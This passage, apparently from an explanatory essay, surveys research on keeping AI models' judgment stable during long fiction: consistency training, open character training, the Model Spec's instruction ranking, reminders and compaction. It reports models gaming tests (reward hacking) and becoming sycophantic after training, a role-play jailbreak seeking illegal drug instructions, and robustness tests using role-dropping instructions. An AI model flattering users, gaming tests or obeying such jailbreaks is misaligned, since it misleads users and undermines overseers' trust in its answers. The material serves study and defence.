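where p_c is the rate of the behaviour with the cue and p₀ the rate without it. In the example of the revenge novel, p_c is 0.17 and p₀ is 0.02. An answer that approves of retaliation earns −0.15 × 0.83, or about −0.12, and one that doesn't approve earns about +0.03. Once the rates match, the reward is zero. If a story about forgiveness pushed approval below its usual rate, the signs would reverse.

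This suits fiction well because the reward depends only on the verdict. The model can keep a grim tone, mention the novel in its reasoning or express sympathy without lowering its reward. The developer could also measure p₀ with the relevant facts r in the context, so that the model can still respond to them.

The new method reduced wrong answers on cues not seen in training as much as the standard method did for Llama, and more for GPT-OSS. It mostly preserved how often the models mentioned the cue, although GPT-OSS mentioned the cue it had trained on less often. The standard method failed on average for GPT-OSS, mainly because of the only test with more than one turn. In that test, the researchers put a wrong answer into the model's earlier reply, and training made the model more likely to stick to it. A co-written novel consists largely of the model's own earlier replies, so this failure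 suggests that single-turn training may work poorly there.

The new method needs fewer questions but much more computation. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions, each in two versions, and sampled 128 answers to each version, for a total of 16,384. If the revenge novel were the cue, the model would have to write half of those answers with thirty chapters in its context.

### Character training

Consistency training preserves whatever answers a model already gives, while character training tries to shape the character that gives them. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of this second technique, which AI companies use privately. They applied it to three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) with 11 characters, including loving, sarcastic and malicious ones.

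Each character had a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as a promise to bring levity even to serious topics. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The smaller model answered the same prompts without the constitution and was then trained to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.

The small model then produced more training text about itself. It gave 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts for reflection, one of which asked it to write a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues trained it on all 12,000 texts, which contained details of the character that were not in the constitution.

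Researchers tested whether a model would stay in character when told to drop it. They added instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" to 500 prompts and trained a classifier to recognise the character from the reply. Characters set by a system prompt often disappeared, and the model went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training held up best on average across the models.

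In another test, the original model answered a question and the trained model had to continue after the user wrote "Tell me more." The table gives the classifier's F1 score, where 1 means it identified every character correctly. The last two columns show how often a judge model rated the character-trained replies more coherent than the alternative.

| Model | F1 without the self-written texts | F1 with them | More coherent than system prompt | More coherent than steering |
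|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89.2% | 78.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 56.5% | 82.1% |

These results show that training can make a character hard to dislodge, but the classifier could succeed by recognising tone alone. When a user asked where to buy steroids, neither the sarcastic Llama nor the loving one helped with the purchase. The sarcastic one joked about the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the loving one gently suggested healthier approaches. Maiya and colleagues say the method changes manner more than content.

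A test of preferences came closer to measuring values. The model had to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which, and a judge inferred its choice from the reply. The results from 25,000 replies were used to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Training therefore changed which traits the models chose as well as how they described themselves, but the test didn't measure how they chose between courses of action.

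The robustness tests used one or two turns rather than long fiction, and all three models have fewer than 10 billion weights. The tests also used brief, explicit instructions to drop a role, whereas a novel exposes the model to someone else's outlook for thirty chapters without any instruction to abandon its own. A developer could adapt the method by adding a statement such as "I can write a cruel character and still answer a sincere question as myself" to the constitution, and by having some of the self-written conversations end with the model stepping out of a long story.

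A model's values can also be firm without being good. The malicious character went through the same training as the loving one. In the experiments with Darwin and the aether, models with intensive character training often stood by the character's false beliefs.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution treats a villain's lines as performative and requires Claude's core principles to hold in every role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) reaches a similar position by ranking instructions. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its adjustable rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally defaults that context can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing.

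Quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority in this ranking, so nothing Mara says in a chapter counts as an instruction. The document also requires the model to keep lower-ranking content from influencing how it interprets higher-ranking principles, whether that content is a direct command, a moral appeal, or one of the model's own earlier messages.

These rules apply less well to revenge advice than to bomb-making. Whether to get back at a colleague is mostly a matter of judgment, and a novel could change the model's advice without changing how it interprets any high-ranking principle. The dark stories in the first experiment contained no instructions, so denying them authority might not have reduced their effect.

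The end of a story is another weak point. The *Model Spec* advises the model to lean towards assuming that earlier context still applies when it can't tell whether a user is following up or changing the subject. That is sensible for most conversations, but a user who finishes a chapter and writes "should I get back at him?" might get Mara's answer.

When a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, ChatGPT drops part of it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant text. The sentence that set up the fiction may be among the oldest, so the model could lose it and keep the chapters that followed.

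OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the *Model Spec* as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The *Model Spec* states that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect it.

### Defences during a conversation

Developers can also intervene without retraining the model. The simplest measure is to start a new conversation, but that removes useful context along with the story. Ding and colleagues found that three models chose the details of their next software action more accurately after a real coding session than after an unrelated one, apparently because the real session contained the necessary file names and error messages. Similarly, a novelist who starts a new conversation loses the plot details established in the old one.

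Compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary, seems to offer a compromise. Ding and colleagues compared models' manner before and after 169 compactions and found an average change of −0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3, which is effectively none. A summary of the revenge novel would probably keep its events and arguments but lose most of the prose. Comparing the model's answers before and after the summary would show whether the prose or the events and arguments had been affecting them.

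Reminders have worked better. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reviews evidence that they may be needed because the opening instructions carry less weight as the conversation grows. The effect of Ding and colleagues' short reminder didn't measurably fade over the stretches they tested, and restating the original instructions around the question worked equally well. The reminder also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted, so it probably nudges models towards assistant-like answers in general. These experiments tested models after coding sessions and mostly scored manner, so they don't show whether a reminder restores moral judgment after a novel.

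Activation capping reduced harmful answers from assigned characters but could weaken a villain's voice. Monitoring the model's reasoning doesn't affect the voice unless the monitor finds a problem. But monitoring depends on the model mentioning what influenced it, which standard consistency training makes less likely.

An application for writers could combine these measures by leaving the chapters alone, inserting a reminder when a user seems to have moved from the story to real life, and offering a new conversation if the question is serious.

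### The costs of holding firm

Models already play villains less convincingly than heroes, and more training against bad behaviour could widen the gap. In one example from Irpan and colleagues, whether Gemini stayed in character while refusing depended on the training method. A jailbreak prompt asked it to play a cocky genius who never declines a challenge, then asked how to make an ingredient for an illegal drug. The model trained on outputs dropped the character and gave a standard refusal, while the one trained on activations kept the cocky tone, warned that the process was dangerous and illegal, and gave no instructions.

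A novelist would want the second reply, because it changes the voice while keeping the same judgment. Irpan and colleagues report that the model trained on activations played along this way more often. However, more than half of the ClearHarm jailbreaks still worked on it, so it stayed in character partly because it was easier to jailbreak. They suggest that training on exact words makes a model's replies less varied, which would also make the villains it plays duller.

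Training could also make the model respond worse to distressed users. Suppose a widow describes her husband's death and then asks whether she was wrong to shout at her sister. If a developer trains the model to answer as it would without the description of the death, it may learn to omit condolences, and perhaps also to ignore her bereavement, which is relevant to how much she is to blame. The developer could preserve the condolences by training the model to match only the verdict, leaving the wording free. To stop the model from ignoring the bereavement, the developer would need a target verdict that takes it into account.

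A reminder can be equally tactless. Ding and colleagues' reminder that the model has no "relational opinions about the user" is harmless after an afternoon of debugging, but it might sound like a rebuff to someone who has just asked for comfort.

Consistency training can also do more lasting harm by entrenching a model's faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave open models one of four faults and then tried seven kinds of consistency training. On average, training on outputs reduced reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) by 48.5 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 10.0, while training on activations reduced reward hacking by 55.2 points and raised sycophancy by 18.8. The rise in sycophancy after training on outputs varied too much between runs to be conclusive, but after training on activations, models became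 less sycophantic in only 10% of runs.

If a model flatters everyone, its answers to plain questions also contain flattery, and training on those answers spreads it. Irpan and colleagues had better results because their models' answers to plain questions were mostly sound. Africa and Mani found a similar difference in Llama, where sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in versions without assistant training and hardly changed in versions with it.

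The same thing could happen with advice about the colleague. Suppose a model's plain answer is too timid, telling people to let the matter go even when they can prove the work was theirs. A novel about injustice at work might contain a good argument for making a formal complaint. Consistency training with an empty context would teach the model to disregard that argument and repeat the timid advice after every story. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as flattery before consistency training, and retesting the model for harmful behaviour afterwards.
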